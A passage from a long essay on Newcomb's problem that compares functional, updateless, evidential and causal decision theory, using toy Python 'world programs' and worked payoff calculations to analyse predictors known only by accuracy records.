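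### Does shared reasoning count as a shared program?

Neal's argument assumes that whatever links the player to other people would have been the same if the player had chosen differently. This seems right for genes and books but is less clear for reasoning, because some of the people in the predictor's sample may have reached their choices in the same way as the player.

Suppose the predictor in the impersonal problem samples 1,000 people, and 100 of them run programs provably equivalent to S. If 420 of the others one-box, there are 520 one-boxers when S one-boxes and 420 when it two-boxes, so S's output decides the forecast and the gap is 1. If only 300 of the others one-box, one-boxers are a minority either way and the gap is 0. Neal's conclusion is therefore correct for this predictor only if the people in the sample who share S's program, if any, are too few to change the majority.

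Human beings don't run provably equivalent programs, but they may share some of their reasoning. Neal gives the example of two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each has arranged a $1,000,000 payment to the other and can replace it with $1,000 for herself. David Lewis had argued that each player in a prisoner's dilemma like this one is a rough simulation of the other, which makes the dilemma a Newcomb problem. Ahmed adds that Alice and Sue may share a process of deliberation, and that Alice can discover its outcome only by completing it.

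Neal accepts that evidential and causal decision theory then disagree, but thinks that defecting is right. He argues that Sue simulates any other embezzler of Alice's type just as well as she simulates Alice, so nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular. This argument doesn't seem decisive, because `agent1` also returns what every equivalent program returns, and S can still infer the forecast from its own output. The answer depends on how much of Alice's reasoning Sue shares.

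Conditioning also doesn't measure how similarly Alice and Sue reason. Suppose Alice's knowledge of people like herself is equivalent to having watched 2a of them, half of whom cooperated. On Neal's figures, her estimate of the chance that Sue cooperates is then 1/(2a + 1) higher if she cooperates herself than if she defects. If she has watched two people, the gap is one third. After about 1,000, it falls below 0.001 and she should defect, even though Sue's reasoning is as similar to hers as it was before.

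Neal elsewhere assumes functionalism, the view that something is a thought because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. He uses this to argue that a detailed simulation of a player would be a conscious being with nearly the same thoughts. A functionalist could go further and say that two brains working through the same argument are running the same program. Neal instead treats whatever Alice and Sue have in common as a common cause, like the lesion.

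MacAskill doubts there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The calculator computes a different function from ours if the sign means "negative" there, but the same function in a different notation if it means "positive". So whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how we choose to read its outputs.

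This example is less of a problem for world programs. Each display can be inferred from the other however we read the minus sign, and S needs only that inference. A predictor that returned "two-box" whenever S returned "one-box" would be just as useful to S once S accounted for the reversal. MacAskill's point about physical systems is stronger. With enough freedom in matching physical states to steps of a computation, some part of the American economy might count as running S, so supposing a different output from S would change the economy as well as the forecast. A world program avoids this only because its author has already decided which processes in the world count as which programs.

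### The jump from statistics to simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor that builds some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, a set of notes or a simulation. MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't require such a representation. The predictor could use the agent's nationality or past behaviour, or paint the transparent box green because the agent finds green hard to resist. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats these correlations as merely statistical, so it would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was the main reason for proposing the theory.

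Demski suggested to MacAskill that the theory's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, since the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Accepting it is less of a problem for an updateless agent, whose reason for one-boxing was always that a different output would have meant a different forecast.

MacAskill also argues that functional decision theory's recommendation changes too abruptly. In his example, a lesion makes people more likely to one-box and also determines, by some natural process, whether the opaque box contains money. The theory recommends two-boxing. If another agent instead examines the lesion and fills the box when it indicates one-boxing, MacAskill expects the theory's supporters to switch to one-boxing. He asks why it should matter that the same influence now passes through an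 agent.

It shouldn't, and supporters of the theory don't have to say it does. The lesion would be the same whatever S returned, so an agent who looks only at the lesion would make the same forecast. The gap is zero in both versions.

His other version is harder to answer. It starts with a process that only produces a statistical regularity and gradually makes it more like a predictor that models the agent. At some point the advice must change from two-boxing to one-boxing, so a tiny physical difference determines which choice is rational.

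The natural reply is that dependence comes in degrees. To test this, let a predictor run S with probability t and otherwise look up the agent's nationality:

```
def blend(t):
    if chance(t):
        prediction = S("two boxes")
        if chance(0.1):
            prediction = other(prediction)
    else:
        prediction = "one-box" if nation == "Scottish" else "two-box"
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))
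```

With the same players as before, this predictor correctly predicts 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers at every value of t. But the gap is 0.8t, so one-boxing is worth 800,000t − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing. This difference rises from −$1,000 when t is 0 to $799,000 when t is 1.

The advice still changes abruptly when t reaches 0.00125. An abrupt change in value would be much worse, but the two choices are worth the same at that point, so choosing the wrong one near it costs almost nothing. Abrupt changes in advice are also not specific to functional decision theory. Suppose that with probability t somebody decides whether to fill the box after watching the player choose, and otherwise decides beforehand by tossing a coin. Causal decision theory then switches to one-boxing when t passes 0.001.

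`blend` avoids a jump in the gap because it mixes two predictors whose gaps we already know. MacAskill's sequence alters a single predictor. The predictor might first use nationality, then a school arithmetic test, then a test of how the child weighs risks, then the child's own argument about Newcomb's problem, and finally a model of the adult's reasoning. Suppose each version is right 90 percent of the time. If Q either counts as computing S's function or doesn't, the gap jumps from 0 to 0.8 at some step, and the advantage of one-boxing rises by $800,000. Treating dependence as a matter of degree removes the jump only if something determines the gaps for the versions in between.

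A theory of partial dependence would have to specify how S's output could have been different. In the shared-subroutine case, it would have to assign weights to a change in `compare` and a change in `final_check`, then determine what Q would have returned after each. The predictor's record is the same at every step, so the theory couldn't derive the answer from it. The theory would also have to give nearly equal gaps to nearly identical predictors.

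It would also need to limit how far back the change may go, for the same reason that a restriction was needed on Schwarz's supposition about what kind of agent one is. If S may change only its present reasoning, the smoking lesion stays fixed, but so does the result of a childhood test that measured an early version of that reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph doesn't settle where to set this limit, because whoever draws the arrows has to choose the limit first.

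Until someone has such a theory, S has to make do with an estimate of v. With the usual prizes a rough estimate is often enough, since in the shared-subroutine case S should one-box if v is above 0.00125. With $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, S should one-box only if v is above 0.125, and two people who agreed about every line of both programs could still estimate v differently enough to disagree about what S should do.

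## A predictor known only by its 90 percent record

In the cases so far, S knew something about how the predictor worked. In many statements of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows only that the predictor has been right 90 percent of the time. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent looks inside Omega_Predict to judge how accurate it is. Here the agent already knows the predictor's accuracy and can't look inside.

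### Base rates

When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of the problem, he saw nothing puzzling in a 90 percent record. As Neal recounts, Stalnaker thought it obvious that one should take both boxes and assumed that nearly everyone would. A predictor could then forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right about 90 percent of the time. Stalnaker was wrong about people, who divide much more evenly. But where 90 percent of people do two-box, this program has the record he described:

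```
def constant():
    return payoff("two-box", S("two boxes"))
```

Like the predictor that always wrote down "one-box", it has a response gap of zero. One-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000.

The predictor is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, which a single overall figure conceals. How much it conceals depends on how many people one-box. Let b be the share of one-boxers, r1 the predictor's success rate with them, and r2 its success rate with two-boxers. A 90 percent record means only that

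b × r1 + (1 − b) × r2 = 0.9.

The predictor forecasts one-boxing for a share r1 of one-boxers and a share 1 − r2 of two-boxers. An observer would see the difference between these shares, r1 + r2 − 1, in the record.

| Share of players who one-box | Smallest observed gap | Largest observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.89 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

If half the players one-box, a 90 percent record means the observed gap must be 0.8. If only 5 percent one-box, a predictor with that record does worse than `constant`, which would be right 95 percent of the time.

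Even the observed gap is only a correlation. The predictor that looked up each player's nationality had an observed gap of 0.8 but a response gap of zero.

### A dispute about the missing 10 percent

Two commenters argued about this in a LessWrong discussion that began in March 2012. One of them, the questioner, had suggested that a causal decision theorist could one-box against an infallible predictor, because the agent might be inside the predictor's simulation. The questioner thought this reasoning failed for a fallible predictor, since the right choice would then depend on the nature of the noise. On this view, the agent should two-box if the predictor relied on psychological tests from the agent's childhood, but one-box if it simulated the agent perfectly and then added a random error.

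The respondent answered that every model leaves out details that could change the outcome, and that an agent can only use what it knows. The respondent also argued by contradiction that if people consistently used the point about childhood tests to beat the predictor, its accuracy couldn't be 90 percent.

The questioner's two verdicts are correct for the programs they describe, except that a childhood test might have measured an early version of the agent's current reasoning. The proof by contradiction fails for two reasons.

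The questioner gave one of them by asking what would happen if only 10 percent of players used the argument. Suppose the test classifies everyone correctly except for some players it marks as one-boxers who later talk themselves into taking both boxes. If these players are 10 percent of the population, the predictor is still right 90 percent of the time, and each of these players leaves with $1,001,000.

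The other reason is that a player can two-box on good grounds without making the predictor wrong. When the test marks someone as a two-boxer and that person then two-boxes because of the argument, the record improves. If every player against `constant` accepted the argument, the predictor's accuracy would rise to 100 percent. A record therefore limits how many two-boxers find a million dollars in the opaque box, but not how many of them were right to two-box.

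The respondent then stated the problem more carefully. In this version, the agent knows the 90 percent figure but knows of no correlation between the players' properties and the correctness of the forecasts, and the players in the record didn't differ from the agent in any way it considers relevant. The questioner came to accept this version. `constant` is right about two-boxers and wrong about one-boxers, so its success is correlated with a property of the players. The questioner concluded that the corrected problem describes a predictor that always gets the right answer and then changes it 10 percent of the time.

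That conclusion seems too strong. An agent who has never thought about nationality knows of no correlation with it, but doesn't thereby know that there is none. Even if there were no correlation at all, that wouldn't quite be enough. A predictor might read a gene that determines every player's choice, then err at random one time in ten. Its errors would be unrelated to anything about the players, yet the gene, like the smoking lesion, would be the same whatever S returned.

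The respondent added that the corrected problem contains a dependence that the agent's decision can't break. If so, the response gap is stipulated in the problem, and readers no longer have to infer it from the record.

The questioner also asked what the probability of 0.9 was conditional on. If the agent knows that the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, the probability of a correct forecast is the share of two-boxers. If it knows that the predictor simulates players and then adds noise, the 0.9 means something else. For an agent that knows neither, the questioner suggested Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones, but noted that it can't be computed. An updateless agent can do something similar with a shorter list of hypotheses.

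### Weighing the mechanisms

Suppose S gives weight w to `flip`, the exact call with a 10 percent error, and divides the remaining weight among programs in which the forecast doesn't depend on S's output. One-boxing gains $799,000 under `flip` and loses $1,000 under each of the others, so its average gain is

w × 799,000 − (1 − w) × 1,000 = 800,000w − 1,000.

One-boxing is better when w is above 0.00125, or one in 800. Two-boxing is ahead by $200 at w = 0.001, but one-boxing is ahead by $7,000 at w = 0.01 and by $399,000 at w = 0.5. S's choice doesn't depend on how the remaining weight is divided. `constant` leaves everyone's box empty and the nationality predictor fills half of them, but one-boxing costs $1,000 in both cases.

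The program `blend` had the same threshold. In `blend`, a known predictor ran S with a known probability, whereas w measures S's uncertainty about which program it is in.

With prizes of $10 and $1 the threshold is again 0.125, and a doubtful agent might well fall short of that.

S never revises its weights, but the record still affects its decision because the record is part of S's input. A world program that would give S a different record never uses S's answer to this one, so it adds the same amount to both options. (This assumes that no predictor runs S on a record that S won't actually see.) The decision therefore depends on each program's initial weight multiplied by the probability that it produces this record, which is the same product an ordinary Bayesian would use.

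A record of hits and misses alone doesn't change these products much. Suppose S considers every accuracy from 50 to 100 percent equally likely for a noisy exact call, and every share of two-boxers from 0 to 100 percent equally likely for `constant`. The probability of exactly 90 correct forecasts in 100 is then about 2/101 under the noisy call and 1/101 under `constant`, so the record only doubles the odds in favour of the noisy call. This doubling happens to be enough to recommend one-boxing to an agent that started with odds of 1 to 999.

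The record may not help an agent distinguish `flip` from the nationality predictor. If players are split evenly between the two nations, and the nations behave as in the earlier example, each combination of forecast and choice is as common under one predictor as under the other. A longer record therefore doesn't change their relative weights. If these are the only two candidates, an agent that starts with a weight of 0.001 on `flip` will always expect to gain $200 by two-boxing, while one that starts with 0.002 will always expect to gain $600 by one-boxing. Neither has misread the evidence, and no rule described so far determines which weight is correct.

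### Forecasts that run against the choice

The calculation changes again if some of the remaining weight goes to programs with a negative gap, where one-boxing makes a favourable forecast less likely. The predictor in such a program can also have a 90 percent record. For example, it might run every player exactly but misread the output of one make of program, taking "one-box" for "two-box" and vice versa. If a tenth of the players are of that make, the predictor is right 90 percent of the time.

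If S doesn't know its make and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being the misread make, the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as under `flip`. If S does belong to the misread make, the gap is −1.

Let u be the weight on programs in which the predictor misreads S in this way. One-boxing is better only if 0.8w − u is above 0.001, so w must exceed 0.00125 + 1.25u. If u is 0.01, the threshold rises from 0.00125 to 0.01375, eleven times as high. If w is 0.5, S should still one-box unless u is above 0.399.

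A confident agent can therefore disregard this possibility, but an agent that relies on a very small w to justify one-boxing needs a reason to think that a forecast is more likely to follow its choice than to oppose it. If 0.8w and u were equal, the two effects would cancel, leaving only the $1,000 in the transparent box to consider.

The record gives some reason to think the predictor reads S correctly, since a predictor that has usually been right probably doesn't misread most players. That reason is weaker if S is unlike most players, and perhaps few people in the record reasoned about weighted world programs as S does.

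### When a record applies to one player

Two of Neal's conditions determine whether a player may apply a predictor's record to herself. The predictor must be equally accurate for both choices, and the player must have no private knowledge that changes the odds of a correct forecast. Neal allows small departures from both conditions, because no real record would meet them exactly.

He illustrates a failure with a story by Christopher Viger and two co-authors, in which an oracle called Cassandra interviews contestants and correctly predicts what 99 percent of them will choose. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. Her classmates openly scoff at an earlier contestant who took one box. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

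Neal thinks she chose well, though the story seems written to mock her. She could work out before choosing that Cassandra had forecast two-boxing, so she could learn nothing more from the 99 percent figure about what one-boxing would bring.

Neal then changes the story so that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what other philosophers think. She can no longer infer the forecast, but she may suspect that she is atypical. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

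To see how much such private knowledge matters, Neal calculates what a player should believe about a predictor with 70 percent accuracy. The predictor sorts players into two categories of equal size. The player also knows of a second way of dividing players, which the predictor ignores, such as whether they developed a headache while deliberating. She knows which groups she belongs to and how large they are, but starts with no idea how often players in each combination of groups one-box. She rules out rates that would make 70 percent accuracy impossible, then treats her own choice as further evidence.

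| Sizes of the private groups | Chance the forecast is right, larger group | Chance the forecast is right, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 60% and 40% | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| 80% and 20% | 73.5% | 56.2% |

The figures are the same, to within sampling error, whether she takes one box or two. Most of the predictor's record comes from the larger group, so it is weaker evidence about the smaller one. If the player doesn't know the groups' sizes and has no reason to think hers is the larger or the smaller, the figure is again 70 percent.

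Knowing which of the predictor's own categories she is in has a similar effect. If there are no private groups and the categories hold 80 and 20 percent of the population, the figure is 71.7 percent for someone in the larger category and 63.1 percent for someone in the smaller one.

Expectations about how people choose can matter more. In the most extreme example that Neal tabulates, the player belongs to the smaller of those two categories and started out believing that two-boxing was more common in both, especially the larger. She should think the forecast has a 76.9 percent chance of being right if she one-boxes, but only 28.7 percent if she two-boxes.

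An evidential decision theorist would use these figures as q1 and 1 − q2. The gap between them is 0.4 for a player to whom the 70 percent record applies fully, about 0.12 for the 20 percent group in the table, and about 0.06 in the extreme example. All are far above the 0.001 needed to favor one-boxing with the usual prizes, so private knowledge doesn't change the evidential advice in any of Neal's examples. With prizes of $10 and $1, the gap has to exceed 0.1, so evidential decision theory advises the player in the extreme example to two-box.

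These gaps are the wrong measure for an updateless agent, because they describe what a choice is evidence of. A predictor that uses categories can still have a response gap of zero. Neal's conditions establish only that a record is relevant to a player as evidence, which is all he uses them for.

A predictor as crude as `constant` can meet the condition about private knowledge but not the one about equal accuracy. In Neal's impersonal problem, the single forecast is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other.

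### Two games with one description

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem has no answer until someone says more about how the forecast and the choice are related. David Wolpert worked at NASA, and Gregory Benford is a physicist who knew Newcomb and discussed the puzzle with him often. (Newcomb himself would have taken one box, on the ground that there was no point in fighting a godlike being.)

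They describe two players, Fearful and Realist, who draw different diagrams of the situation. In Fearful's diagram, the predictor controls how the forecast depends on the choice, and the player controls only the probability of each choice. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, Fearful does best to one-box. In Realist's diagram, the predictor controls the probability of each forecast, and the player picks a probability of one-boxing that doesn't depend on the forecast. Realist does best to two-box.

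Wolpert and Benford prove that the two diagrams can't both be right. Suppose a player one-boxes half the time and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about either choice. The player then one-boxes 90 percent of the time when the predictor forecast one-boxing, and 10 percent of the time when it forecast two-boxing. The choice therefore varies with the forecast, which Realist's diagram rules out. Only players who always choose the same way avoid the conflict.

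The same proof works for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. The accuracy doesn't affect whether the diagrams conflict, but Fearful should one-box only if it is above 50.05 percent.

The gap in response rates is 0.8 in Fearful's diagram and zero in Realist's. `constant` is an example of Realist's game with a 90 percent record. Separate success rates for one-boxers and two-boxers would reveal that its forecast is unrelated to the choice, because such a forecast can't be right about 90 percent of each group.

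Wolpert and Benford illustrate this by moving the forecast to after the choice, which does not change their mathematics. Fearful now worries that the predictor can find out what the player did. Realist has to believe that the player can hide the choice completely, so that the predictor can only guess. A good record with both kinds of player would be strong evidence against that belief.

In a footnote, Neal replies that Realist's version discards the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill. He adds that two-boxers don't need this version. A forecast can be correlated with a choice that has no effect on it, and causal decision theory uses the probability the agent assigns to each forecast before taking the choice into account.

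The nationality predictor supports Neal here, since its forecasts match 90 percent of one-box choices and 90 percent of two-box choices without depending on the choices themselves. Wolpert and Benford's diagrams contain only the forecast and the choice, so they leave out the player's nationality. A two-boxer can accept the correlation that Fearful points to and explain it by a factor, such as nationality, that influences both the forecast and the choice.

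Neal's reply adds a third kind of program to the two that Wolpert and Benford considered. All three can have a 90 percent record, so the reply doesn't make the problem any better specified.

Neal treats accuracy as evidence about the mechanism because he thinks only simulation could predict people almost perfectly. On that view, 99.99 percent accuracy should raise w a good deal, and 90 percent accuracy should raise it much less.

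### Accuracy as a filter

Someone who knows only the record might try to write a program that contains the record and nothing else. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, by Elena Di Lavore, Bart Jacobs and Mario Román, does this with the filtering method mentioned earlier, for a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time and prizes of $10 and $1. An instruction called `OBSERVE` discards every case that fails a test. The program runs as follows:

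1. Draw the prediction and the choice separately, each with even odds. The four combinations have probability 1/4 each.
2. Draw a signal called "correctness". It is true with probability 4/5 if the prediction matches the choice and 1/5 if it doesn't.
3. Keep only the cases in which the signal is true. Each matching combination retains a probability of 1/4 × 4/5 = 1/5, and each mismatch 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.
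4. Keep only the cases with the choice under consideration, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and average the payoffs.

For one-boxing, the remaining probabilities are 1/5 with a full box and 1/20 with an empty one. They rescale to 4/5 and 1/5, so the average payoff is 4/5 × $10 = $8. For two-boxing, the average payoff is 4/5 × $1 + 1/5 × $11 = $3.

The arithmetic is right, but step 4 assumes that we should evaluate a choice by conditioning on it. If we instead stop after step 3 and hold the forecast fixed, the box is full with probability 1/2, so one-boxing averages $5 and two-boxing $6. Steps 1 to 3 are compatible with both conclusions because they describe a correlation but not what produces it.

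The Newcomb program has no line representing how the predictor reached its forecast. The same authors' treatment of the Monty Hall problem shows why this matters. A car is behind one of three doors, the player picks the middle one, and the host opens the left one to show a goat. If the host knew where the car was and avoided it, switching to the right-hand door wins with probability 2/3. If the host slipped on a banana peel and opened the door by accident, the probability is 1/2. The player sees the same thing in both cases, but the programs give different answers because they represent how the door came to be open.

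The filter could be a real process. Here it is as a world program that calls S:

```
def filtered():
    while True:
        prediction = "one-box" if chance(0.5) else "two-box"
        act = S("two boxes")
        if chance(0.8 if prediction == act else 0.2):
            return payoff(prediction, act)
```

The predictor guesses blindly, and somebody erases most of the rounds with a wrong guess and reruns them. Only the surviving round pays. The surviving forecast is "one-box" 80 percent of the time if S one-boxes and 20 percent of the time if S two-boxes. That response gap of 0.6 means S should one-box, even though nothing examined S. If `OBSERVE` instead describes how an agent updated its beliefs after reading about the record, no rounds are erased and the program doesn't determine the response gap.

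The signal's reliability equals the predictor's accuracy for each choice only because step 1 draws the forecast with even odds. If the predictor instead forecast one-boxing 10 percent of the time before the filter, the same 80 percent signal would produce forecasts that are correct for about 31 percent of one-boxers and 97 percent of two-boxers.

### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

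A more detailed record could change the weights. The table compares three predictors, each in a population where it is right 90 percent of the time overall. The nationality predictor's population has the same mix of Scots and English as before.

| What an observer checks | `flip` | `constant` | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with one-boxers | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Success with two-boxers | 90% | 100% | 90% |
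| Success with Scots who two-box | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Success on a second attempt with players it got wrong | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with players who follow an arbitrary rule | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Separate success rates identify `constant` but don't distinguish `flip` from the nationality predictor. Distinguishing those two requires a comparison within each nation. An observer has to think of nationality before making that comparison, and there may be other categories that nobody has thought of.

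Repeating a forecast doesn't require any such guess. `flip` draws new noise each time, so after a wrong forecast it is usually right on the second attempt, while a predictor that relies on a fixed trait makes the same mistake again. If even one player received two different forecasts, the predictor could not be a fixed table that uses no randomness.

The last row refers to players who choose according to whether the sum of their phone number's digits is even, as in Neal's earlier example. A predictor that runs such a player also computes the sum. Nationality, genes and childhood tests have no plausible connection with whether the sum is even, so predictors that use them should be right about half the time.

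If the players are programs, an observer can submit two versions of one that differ only in their final output. The share of favourable forecasts for each version directly measures q1 and q2 for that program. People can't be edited this way, which is one reason the arbitrary rule is useful.

It can also be a powerful test. Suppose ten players follow the phone-number rule and the predictor is right about nine of them. That sequence is about 40 times as probable under `flip` as under a predictor that is right half the time. Before the test, an agent with a weight of one in 10,000 on `flip`, and the rest on predictors of the other kind, would expect to gain $920 by two-boxing. After the test, its effective weight on `flip` is about 0.004, and it expects to gain about $2,200 by one-boxing, if the predictor treats it as it treated the ten players.
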